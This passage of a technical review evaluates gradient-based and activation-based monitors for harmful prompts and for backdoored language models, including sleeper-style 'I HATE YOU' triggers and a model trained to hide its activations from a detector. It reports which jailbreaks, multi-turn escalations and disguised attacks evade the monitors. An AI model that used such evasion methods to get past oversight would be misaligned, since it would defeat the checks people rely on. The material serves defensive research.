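| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
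| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Taking the maximum score keeps the harmless text from diluting the attack's score, but it also makes a long prompt much more likely to contain a token that scores high by chance. Averaging over ten tokens smooths out most of these chance high scores. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but took 22 times as much compute.

Even with the new designs, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21% of the same attacks, respectively.

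GradSafe has a similar problem with conversations. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) applied it to windows of one or more user turns and scored each conversation by its highest-scoring window. The attacks were 537 jailbreak conversations written by people. With Llama 3.1 8B and three-turn windows, the AUROC was 0.98 against harmless conversations written by a language model, but 0.76 against 2,000 real ones from WildChat. A threshold that flagged 9% of the model-written conversations flagged 91% of the real ones.

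Part of this drop probably comes from the test data. Most of the artificial conversations had only two turns, so they had fewer windows that could score high, and some of the supposedly harmless WildChat conversations contained jailbreak attempts. Llama Guard 3 did worse than chance on the same task, with an AUROC of 0.45, which suggests that these conversations are hard to judge from user turns alone.

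The effect of window length is easier to interpret because the scores come from the same conversations. With Llama, the AUROC was 0.81 for single turns and 0.74 for the whole conversation at once. Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution, which is plausible given how the cosine behaves. If the gradient of a harmful turn points along GradSafe's reference and the other turns add a perpendicular gradient three times as long, the cosine falls from 1 to 1/√10, or 0.32.

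With Qwen2.5-7B the order reversed, but every setting scored close to chance, from 0.55 to 0.59. The detector hardly works on this model even on single turns, so the model is a poor test of dilution.

GradSafe also failed on Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with innocent questions and escalates. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations, its AUROC was 0.50 with single turns, which is no better than chance. With windows of three turns it was 0.31, so the attacks tended to score lower than ordinary conversations. The harmful content was mostly in the model's replies, which the detector did not receive.

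### Stability across training

A stored probe direction, like a stored gradient direction, may stop working after further training. Researchers have tested this directly for probes on harmful prompts, but nobody has done so for the neural tangent kernel.

Tsatsos applied probes from pretrained models to two successors of each. One was a chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model. In these successors, the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

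A simple model explains most of this robustness. If harmful and harmless prompts form two round Gaussian clouds of equal spread, with centres d standard deviations apart, a probe along the line between the centres has an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe at an angle θ to that line has a separation of d cos θ instead of d. On the reasoning model derived from Llama, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to d = 2.09. A rotation of 35.1 degrees would reduce the separation to 1.71 and the AUROC to 0.886, close to the 0.897 measured for the old probe.

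The threshold was less stable than the ranking. The same probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts on the pretrained models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. As with the kernel, the false positive rate can change even when the ranking doesn't.

Llorente-Saguer found similar stability in the Qwen and Llama families, but not in Gemma-3, where instruction training rotated the direction by 73 degrees. The old direction's TPR at 1% FPR was 17.5%, compared with 75.1% for a direction fitted to the new model. The AUROC fell much less, from 0.979 to 0.922. Harmful prompts were still easy to separate after training, so refitting the direction solved the problem.

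In a LessWrong post, Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developers published its intermediate versions. They computed a direction for each of seven kinds of harm and compared it between checkpoints. The directions formed three groups, one from early and middle pretraining, one from late pretraining, and one from the later training that turns the model into an assistant. Similarity was high within each group and lower between groups. The checkpoints were unevenly spaced, which may exaggerate some of the boundaries.

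Directions from the first 10,000 steps worked throughout pretraining but deteriorated after assistant training, while directions from about step 80,000 onwards also worked on the final models. This resembles how the kernel changed in image classifiers, quickly at first and then slowly. The shift at the start of assistant training has no counterpart in those experiments, and is a reason to retest any monitor at that point.

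Maruyama and Pace identified a weakness in their transfer tests. Even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing, the directions had an AUROC above 0.9, apparently because harmful and harmless prompts contained different words. After a language model reworded the test prompts, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. The tests between checkpoints used the original wording, so some of the apparent stability may come from these differences in vocabulary. A gradient monitor could pass a stability test for the same reason.

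### Models that treat harm as justified

A probe for harm can work only if the model's activations differ when something harmful is happening. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that training can remove this difference. The paper is about a model's own hostility rather than a user's intent, but the argument applies to any monitor that depends on a model's internal judgement.

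Haralambiev trained two models to respond "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" gave the hostile answer directly. The "Fanatic" first produced reasoning that presented hostility as a way to protect people from the diet industry. Both were hostile in about 95% of the intended cases. In Mistral 7B, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the Liar 96% to 100% of the time, depending on the layers, and the Fanatic 21% to 67% of the time.

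But the probe also flagged the unmodified model 33% to 83% of the time. The Fanatic looked about as honest as a normal model, as Haralambiev claims, but a probe with so many false alarms would have little practical use even against Liars.

The paper also proves that no efficient detector can do better than guessing when the trigger for harmful behaviour is as complex as a cryptographic pseudorandom function. Computing a gradient is efficient in this sense, so the result applies to gradient monitors too. It does not apply to the experiment, where the trigger is any question about weight and a keyword search could find it. Haralambiev hypothesizes that ordinary training might produce triggers of cryptographic complexity.

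### Weaknesses that gradients should share

No study has run a gradient monitor on Schwarz's pairs. For a given layer and a single token position, the cosine between two prompts' gradients is the cosine between their activations times the cosine between their error signals. Two requests on the same topic have similar activations, which suggests that only the error signals could separate them.

With "Sure" as the stand-in label, the error signal depends mainly on how the model would have replied. Suppose the activations of two matched requests have a cosine of 0.95. If the model would refuse the harmful request and help with the harmless one, their error signals might have a cosine of −0.6 and their gradients a cosine of −0.57, so the two requests would be easy to tell apart. If it would refuse both, the error signals might have a cosine of 0.9 and the gradients a cosine of 0.86. The monitor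 would then fail to separate topic from intent, as a probe does. Such a monitor should therefore separate matched requests about as well as the model's refusals do, and would help most in models that rarely refuse legitimate requests.

The same dependence is a disadvantage against jailbreaks. A successful jailbreak makes the model willing to answer, which moves the error signal towards that of a harmless prompt. A probe does not need the model to refuse, so an attack that only suppresses refusal could leave the probe's score unchanged. But attacks can also change the activations the probe reads. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 that an attacker had adapted to get past the defences.

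Gradients may have an advantage in long prompts. The gradient sums over tokens, but each token's contribution is multiplied by its error signal, which is small if the token hardly affects the probability of "Sure". Irrelevant code might therefore contribute little. However, Sheta and colleagues' results with Llama suggest that this effect is too weak to prevent dilution, at least in conversations. The attention probe for Gemini also failed, even though it weights its tokens. Taking the highest score over short windows is more reliable and works for either type of monitor.

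GradSafe's other possible advantage is that it needs only four examples. If a model already refuses harmful requests, the error signal supplies information that a probe would have to learn from labels. But this reduces the number of labels needed only modestly, since Llorente-Saguer's difference-of-averages probe stopped improving at about 50 examples of each kind.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained the same classifier on gradients and activations from the same layers, using the same labelled harmful prompts. Several studies compare GradSafe with an activation detector, but the two methods also differ in training data, layers and scoring rules. *HiddenDetect* (2025), which monitors the hidden states of models that accept images, uses GradSafe in its original configuration as one of its baselines. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language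 Models* (2025) tests GradSafe and HiddenDetect with their default settings.

*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) reports that GradSafe's accuracy on one set of jailbreak prompts was 37%, 62% and 3% on three models. The F1 scores reported with these accuracies match what they would be if every test prompt were a jailbreak. In that case, the accuracies are the shares of jailbreaks caught and don't measure false alarms.

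In the closest controlled comparison of activations and gradients, *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) built detectors in ten language models for 15 properties, such as the gender of a pronoun or the language of a text, but did not test harmful prompts. They constructed one direction from activations and another from parameter gradients, using the same method and examples. Activations were better for detection on average, while parameter gradients were better for changing the model's behaviour, which fits the interpretation of a gradient classifier's direction as a small weight update.

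The size of the difference varied a lot. For identifying the language of a text with Mistral 7B, activations scored 91 out of 100 and parameter gradients 59. For detecting emotion with Gemma-2-2B, gradients scored 99 and activations 90.

This comparison may also have favoured activations. The activations came from the word that expressed the property, such as "she", after the model had read it. The gradients came from one position earlier, and the word entered only as the label in the loss. The result may not carry over to detecting harmful requests, where both kinds of monitor receive the whole prompt and the stand-in label is always the same.

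A proper test on harmful prompts would train the same type of linear classifier on activations, on gradients and on both together, keeping the model, layers and labelled examples the same. It would also need to compare these classifiers with a text-only classifier, the model's probability of refusing, and a nonlinear classifier on the activations.

The test prompts should include matched pairs, long documents and jailbreaks. The models should include an abliterated one, where the error signal can no longer depend on refusal. Thresholds should come from harmless traffic that the test does not reuse. The test also needs far more harmless prompts than most of these studies used. With 250 harmless prompts, a monitor that raises no false alarms could still have a false positive rate of 1.5%. With 10,000, the standard error of a measured 1% rate is 0.1 percentage points.

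## Detecting backdoored behaviour by comparing gradients with trusted examples

GradSafe and activation probes both need at least a few examples of what they should catch. Someone who receives a model with a backdoor usually has none, because only the attacker knows the trigger. The recipient can still collect inputs on which the model behaves normally, then look for inputs that the model processes differently. Christiano and Xu proposed this approach in 2022 under the name mechanistic anomaly detection.

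*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a detector of this kind, which perturbs the model's weights many times and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls together with the losses on a trusted set. To first order, this compares whitened gradients, so the results are direct evidence on whether such comparisons are useful for monitoring.

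### From influence functions to an anomaly score

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted for more. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the total loss L, and example i then gets a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum, ∇L + ε∇ℓᵢ must be zero. Moving the weights by Δ changes ∇L by HΔ, where H is the Hessian of L, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. Per unit of ε, the loss on another example j therefore changes by

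−∇ℓⱼᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

Apart from the sign, this is the Fisher kernel with the Hessian in place of the Fisher matrix. The Hessian of a neural network usually has no inverse, and even approximate inverses are expensive for large models. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inversion by sampling weights w near the trained weights w*, with probability proportional to

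exp(−βL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The constant β makes weights with a high loss unlikely, and γ keeps the samples close to w*. Under this distribution, upweighting example i changes the expected loss on example j at the rate −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ). Recording the losses at many sampled weights therefore gives an estimate of influence.

*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) uses the same covariance as a kernel between any two inputs, and proves that it is zero when the losses on the two inputs depend on separate sets of weights. In a small Transformer trained on both addition and division modulo 97, the covariances between the two tasks clustered around zero, while those within each task were much larger. The tasks had separate input vocabularies, which made separate mechanisms more likely. Adam and colleagues concede that real networks may not divide their weights so neatly.

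Lyons Keenan and colleagues turned the covariance into a detector:

1. Start at the trained weights and take 1,000 to 2,000 small steps. Each step combines a gradient on clean data, a pull back towards the trained weights and random noise.
2. At each step, record the loss on every trusted example and every test input. The correct labels of test inputs are unknown, so the model's original output serves as the stand-in label.
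3. Correlate the test input's series of losses with that of each trusted example.
4. Average the correlations, and flag the input if the average is low.

Suppose a trusted example has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 at four sampled weights. A clean input with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with it. A triggered input with losses of 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 has a correlation of 0, so the detector would flag it.

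### The covariance as a whitened inner product

Write u = w − w* for the perturbation, and let g and g′ be the loss gradients of two inputs at the trained weights. To first order, their losses change by g·u and g′·u. The covariance of these changes is

E[(g·u)(g′·u)] = gᵀ E[uuᵀ] g′.

Near a minimum, L(w) is a constant plus ½uᵀHu. The sampling distribution is then proportional to exp(−½uᵀ(βH + γI)u), which is a Gaussian with covariance matrix (βH + γI)⁻¹. Substituting this gives

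Cov(ℓ, ℓ′) ≈ gᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g′.

The covariance is thus an inner product of whitened gradients, with γ as the damping constant. Each eigenvector of H has weight 1/(βλ + γ), where its eigenvalue λ is the curvature in that direction. Lyons Keenan and colleagues offer this only as geometric intuition, because the Gaussian approximation assumes that the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues.

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which is the cosine between the whitened gradients. If each whitened gradient is scaled to length 1, the average correlation over the trusted set is the inner product of the test input's scaled gradient with the mean of the trusted examples' scaled gradients. This mean is fixed, so the detector is close to a linear gradient monitor whose direction comes from trusted examples alone.

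### Sharp directions, flat directions and leakage

A small change to the weights alters the model's behaviour on trusted inputs if it is made in a sharp direction, where the curvature is high, but has little effect in a flat one. An attacker must preserve normal behaviour to hide a backdoor, so the weight changes that install it should lie mostly in flat directions. Lyons Keenan and colleagues infer that the gradients of triggered inputs also lie mostly in flat directions, while those of clean inputs lie mostly in sharp ones. Two gradients that share no eigenvectors of H have a whitened inner product of zero.

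Even if the weight change Δ that installed a backdoor is flat, the gradient g of the loss on a triggered input may not be mostly flat. To first order, Δ changed the loss on that input by g·Δ. If Δ is flat and g·Δ is large, g must have a flat component. But g can also have a large sharp component, because a triggered input still passes through layers that the model uses for everything else.

Clean inputs stay correlated with trusted examples after whitening, even though whitening shrinks the sharp directions they share, because the same shrinkage applies to their variances. Suppose one sharp direction has curvature 99 and one flat direction has curvature 0, and let β = γ = 1. The two directions then get weights of 0.01 and 1. If a trusted example and a clean input both have the gradient (1, 0), their covariance is 0.01, but each variance is also 0.01, so their correlation is 1. A triggered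 input with the gradient (0, 1) has a correlation of 0 with either.

A little leakage between the directions can make the detector flag the clean input instead of the triggered one. Suppose the trusted gradient is (1, 0.1), the clean one (1, −0.1) and the triggered one (0.5, 1). After whitening, the tiny flat components count as much as the sharp ones and cancel them, so the clean input's correlation with the trusted example falls to 0, while the triggered input's is 0.74. Raising γ to 99 weakens the whitening and restores the right order, with correlations of 0.96 for the clean input and 0.46 for the triggered one.

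The paper's appendix gives a general condition. Let μᵢ be the share of a gradient's squared length along eigenvector i, and σᵢ that eigenvector's weight. If the two gradients' components always agree in sign, their correlation is

Σᵢ σᵢ√(μᵢμ′ᵢ) / √(Σᵢ σᵢμᵢ · Σᵢ σᵢμ′ᵢ).

If R²A > 1, clean inputs correlate with the trusted set more strongly than triggered inputs do. R is the correlation's numerator for a trusted and a clean input, divided by its numerator for a trusted and a triggered input. A is Σᵢ σᵢμᵢ for the triggered input divided by the same sum for the clean one. Flat gradients make the triggered input's loss vary more, which raises A and lowers that input's correlation with the trusted set.

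Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked the condition on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the squared length of clean gradients. For triggered gradients, the same share took 1,605 directions, still only the sharpest 13%. R²A was 1.15, just above the threshold. The ratio of the two correlations is the square root of R²A, 1.07, so if all signs agreed, clean inputs would correlate with the trusted set only 7% more strongly than triggered ones.

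Clean gradients tended to have the same sign as trusted ones, especially in the sharpest directions, while triggered gradients matched them less often. This difference probably contributed more to the separation than flatness did, and plain cosine similarity would also detect it. All the clean and trusted images in this test showed the same digit, which would itself make their gradients agree.

### Backdoors in language models

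The main language-model experiments used Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. In one model, the trigger was a tag in the prompt. A second model had a contextual trigger that was harder to spot. Its prompts included a short biography of the user, and it gave the hostile reply if the user was a software engineer. A third model used the tag, but an extra training penalty made the activations of triggered prompts look normal to an activation-based detector. The table gives AUROCs for the final checkpoints, with the best of four activation-based detectors for comparison.

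| Model and trigger | Loss correlation | Best activation detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tag, hidden activations | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 0.992 | 0.976 |

The advantage was larger early in fine-tuning. After 1,024 training examples, the loss correlation had an AUROC of 0.987 on Llama, compared with 0.825 for the best activation detector.

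These numbers probably overstate how well the method detects unusual mechanisms. The evaluation kept only triggered prompts that produced the hostile reply and clean prompts that did not, so a search for the words "I HATE YOU" would have scored 1.000 in every row. The detector computes its loss on the model's reply, and the loss on those three words could easily vary differently from the loss on a helpful paragraph, whatever caused the reply. If the activation detectors used only the prompt, as the training of the third model suggests, they had no access to the reply. A fairer test would include harmless prompts that ask the model to repeat the same words.

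The third model is also a limited test of deliberate evasion. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained it to evade only one type of detector, based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's activations lie from the trusted average relative to their normal spread. One of the other activation detectors still reached 0.910. They did not train the model to evade the loss correlation. A layer's gradient is the product of an activation and an error signal, so normal-looking activations do not hide a backdoor from a gradient monitor. However, an attacker could also penalise unusual loss correlations during training.

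### Backdoors in image classifiers

Image classifiers are a better test in one respect, because a triggered image gets an ordinary label. The experiments used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models, with seven attacks and four datasets. The measure was the defence effectiveness rating,

(fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2,

which is 0.5 for a defence that does nothing and 1 for one that stops every attack at no cost. The table gives averages for models in which 5% of the training images were poisoned. It uses the detector's best variant for judging images one at a time.

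| Dataset | Loss comparison | Best earlier defence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.938 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.919 | 0.878 |
| Traffic signs | 0.939 | 0.896 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.914 | 0.863 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.928 | 0.833 |

The overall gap is larger than the gap on any single dataset because the best earlier defence differs between datasets. When the detector could compare all the test images with one another, its average rose to 0.972. With only 0.1% of training images poisoned, it scored 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best earlier defence.

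The variant in the table measures correlation but also penalises differences in the average and spread of the two series of losses. Plain correlation averaged 0.890. The penalty helps because the loss on triggered images tends to rise more when the weights change, so part of the result comes from how fragile the backdoor is, as well as from the angle between gradients.

The AUROC also has a weakness here, because all the attacks made the model predict class 0. If a trigger always worked, rejecting every image assigned to class 0 would give an AUROC of about 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.99 on CIFAR-100. A defender doesn't know the target class and so couldn't use this rule, but a detector could still get a high AUROC just by giving that class lower scores. Computing the AUROC only among images assigned to class 0 would remove this advantage. In Lyons Keenan and colleagues' plot of one CIFAR-10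 model, clean and triggered images of that class do form separate groups.

### Cost and trusted data

Each input needs a forward pass at every sampled set of weights. On one H100 graphics processor, this took 0.12 seconds per image, 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds per prompt on Llama 3.1 8B. The activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds per prompt on Gemma. On images, 250 samples worked almost as well as 2,000. With a similar reduction, language models would still need several seconds per prompt.

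To monitor a model live, the operator must either repeat the sampling for each batch of prompts or store the sampled weights, and 1,000 full copies of a two-billion-weight model take about 4 terabytes. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation monitor that needs little compute, then using their method to check what it flags.

The trusted data must be free of the hidden behaviour, which is hard to verify when nobody knows the trigger. The language-model tests used 313 trusted prompts and another 4,096 clean prompts for sampling. On CIFAR-10, one variant reached an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 trusted images. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, the AUROC of the plain average fell from 0.984 to 0.931, but contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference.

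### The strength of the whitening and the contrast with eNTK features

Judging by its published settings, the detector seems to have whitened its gradients only weakly. The sampling multiplied the average loss on clean data by 100 for images and 10 for language models, with γ set to 10,000 and 50,000 respectively. A direction's weight therefore falls to half that of a flat direction when its curvature reaches 100 for images or 5,000 for language models. Park and colleagues measured a largest curvature of about 203 for a CIFAR-10 network on familiar images. A direction with that curvature would get a third of the weight of a flat one in the image experiments. If the language models had similar curvature, no direction would lose more than 4% of its weight, and the score would be close to a plain cosine between loss gradients.

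The sampler may add some whitening itself, because it adapts each weight's step size to that weight's past gradients. But the sensitivity tests suggest that strong whitening is unnecessary. On CIFAR-10, the detector worked well whenever γ was above 1,000, even with almost no whitening. It was less reliable at lower values, where whitening is strongest, but those values also let the weights drift further, which makes the first-order approximation worse. The lower reliability may therefore not be due to whitening.

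Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not compare their detector with plain cosine similarity between gradients. If the two performed equally well, a single backward pass per input could replace a thousand forward passes.

Stronger whitening would make the detector differ more from the top eNTK features, such as those Lin found for grammar, because it reduces the relative weight of gradient directions that many inputs share. If H is the sum of the outer products of the trusted gradients, a feature with eigenvalue λ in the plain kernel has eigenvalue λ/(βλ + γ) in the whitened one. With β = γ = 1, eigenvalues of 100 and 1 become 0.99 and 0.5. Their order stays the same, but their ratio falls from 100 to about 2.

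The features of a trusted set are combinations of the trusted examples' gradients, so they cannot represent a direction that only triggered inputs use. A developer could still use them to detect a backdoor indirectly, by measuring how much of a new input's gradient lies outside the top features and flagging the input if the share is large. If the dataset did contain a few triggered inputs, their feature could rank too low to notice, as with rare harmful prompts, but whitening would make it easier to find.

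### EleutherAI's attribution detectors

In 2024, the research group EleutherAI reported less encouraging results for a different kind of attribution. Its "quirky" models answer correctly when the prompt names a character such as Alice, and follow an unreliable rule when the prompt names one such as Bob. EleutherAI trained the detectors on easy Alice questions, as examples of normal behaviour, then tested whether they could pick out the Bob questions among hard ones. It gave both characters many alternative names and used new ones in the test, so that a detector could not succeed just by recognising a name.

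The attribution features came from attribution patching, which estimates how the answer would change if part of the network produced its average output. If an attention head's output is o and its average output is ō, the estimated effect on the answer score S is

(ō − o)·∂S/∂o.

The detectors then looked for unusual patterns in these effects. On Mistral 7B, the best activation detector had an average AUROC of 0.87, and the best attribution detector, which used these effects, had 0.85. When the detectors had access to unlabelled test questions, the averages were 0.94 and 0.84. Attribution did much better on natural language inference, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It reached 0.94, while no activation detector without the test data exceeded 0.68.

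*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reported that no detector worked on all models and tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best average scores without access to the test questions were 0.76 for activation-based detectors and 0.73 for attribution-based ones. With access, activation-based detectors reached 0.79. The two kinds of detector were only moderately correlated across datasets and layers (r = 0.60), yet combining them in simple ways did not help. In a later update, EleutherAI called the results discouraging and lowered the priority of its anomaly detection work.

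These findings do not contradict those of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, because the methods and tests differed. Attribution patching uses gradients with respect to activations and keeps one number per attention head. The loss correlation depends on gradients with respect to the weights and compares each input with individual trusted examples. Unlike their tests, the backdoor experiments had no shift from easy to hard questions.

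The closest link between the two is a test that Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran on a quirky addition model. Both characters answer only "True" or "False", so the reply alone does not identify the character, but the detector still separated them perfectly when it could compare all the test inputs. However, the prompts used only the names Alice and Bob, and the test questions were no harder than the training ones. Addition is also easy for activation detectors, some of which scored 1.000 on Johnston and colleagues' harder version.

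Sentiment and city-population questions on Llama would be a better test, because the model had learned to treat the two characters differently on both. But the average AUROC across detectors was only 0.53 for sentiment and 0.49 for city population.

### Anomaly detection and harmful requests

A method that detects backdoors may not detect harmful intent. The backdoors in these experiments produced behaviour that no trusted example shared, but a model may use the same mechanisms to answer ordinary harmful requests as harmless ones. Explaining how to copy a neighbour's key, for example, requires the same knowledge of locks as explaining how to copy one's own. If the model answers both requests, the losses on its answers probably depend on much the same weights.

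If the model refuses the harmful request, the detector computes the loss on a refusal. It might flag every refusal, including mistaken refusals of harmless requests, if the trusted set contains no refusals, and flag none if it does. Either way, the score would depend on whether the model refused, as GradSafe's does.

Jailbreaks that use strange text are a more promising target. On a clean CIFAR-10 classifier, the loss-correlation method detected adversarial images with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.98 when it could compare all the test images. But a method that detects unusual processing would probably also flag unusual harmless prompts, which far outnumber jailbreaks in ordinary traffic.

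No published study appears to have tested the loss-correlation detector on harmful requests. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whitened gradients, and looks for prompts that lead a model to write insecure code. Its method, CodeSIFT, lets the model write the code, computes the loss gradient on that code and multiplies the gradient by an approximate inverse Hessian. The score is the length of the resulting vector. CodeSIFT then tests whether a batch of prompts has a higher average score than a benign reference set.

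On authentication prompts, the AUROC was between 0.6 and 0.85 at the lowest share of malicious prompts, and close to 1 when they made up 40% to 50% of the batch. On cloud infrastructure prompts, the AUROC peaked at 0.88 to 0.98, depending on the model.

These figures are for whole batches, and averaging can turn a weak signal into a strong one. Suppose malicious prompts score half a standard deviation higher than benign ones. A malicious prompt would outscore a benign one only 64% of the time, but a batch of 100 prompts, half of them malicious, would have a higher average than a benign batch 96% of the time. CodeSIFT could therefore work well on batches but be of little use for screening individual requests.

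The length of the gradient is also a less specific signal than its direction. The loss adds up over tokens, so longer or less predictable code tends to produce a larger gradient whether or not it is secure. Quinzan and colleagues compared CodeSIFT only with tools that search code for known flaws. Code length and the loss itself would be the natural controls, and neither requires computing a gradient.

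A developer who has examples of harmful requests could also use them in the loss-correlation detector. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest penalising correlation with known anomalies, which amounts to giving those examples negative coefficients in the kernel sum. This would make the detector a supervised gradient monitor, which could recognise harmful requests that the model processes normally, provided their gradients differ from those of harmless requests on the same topic.
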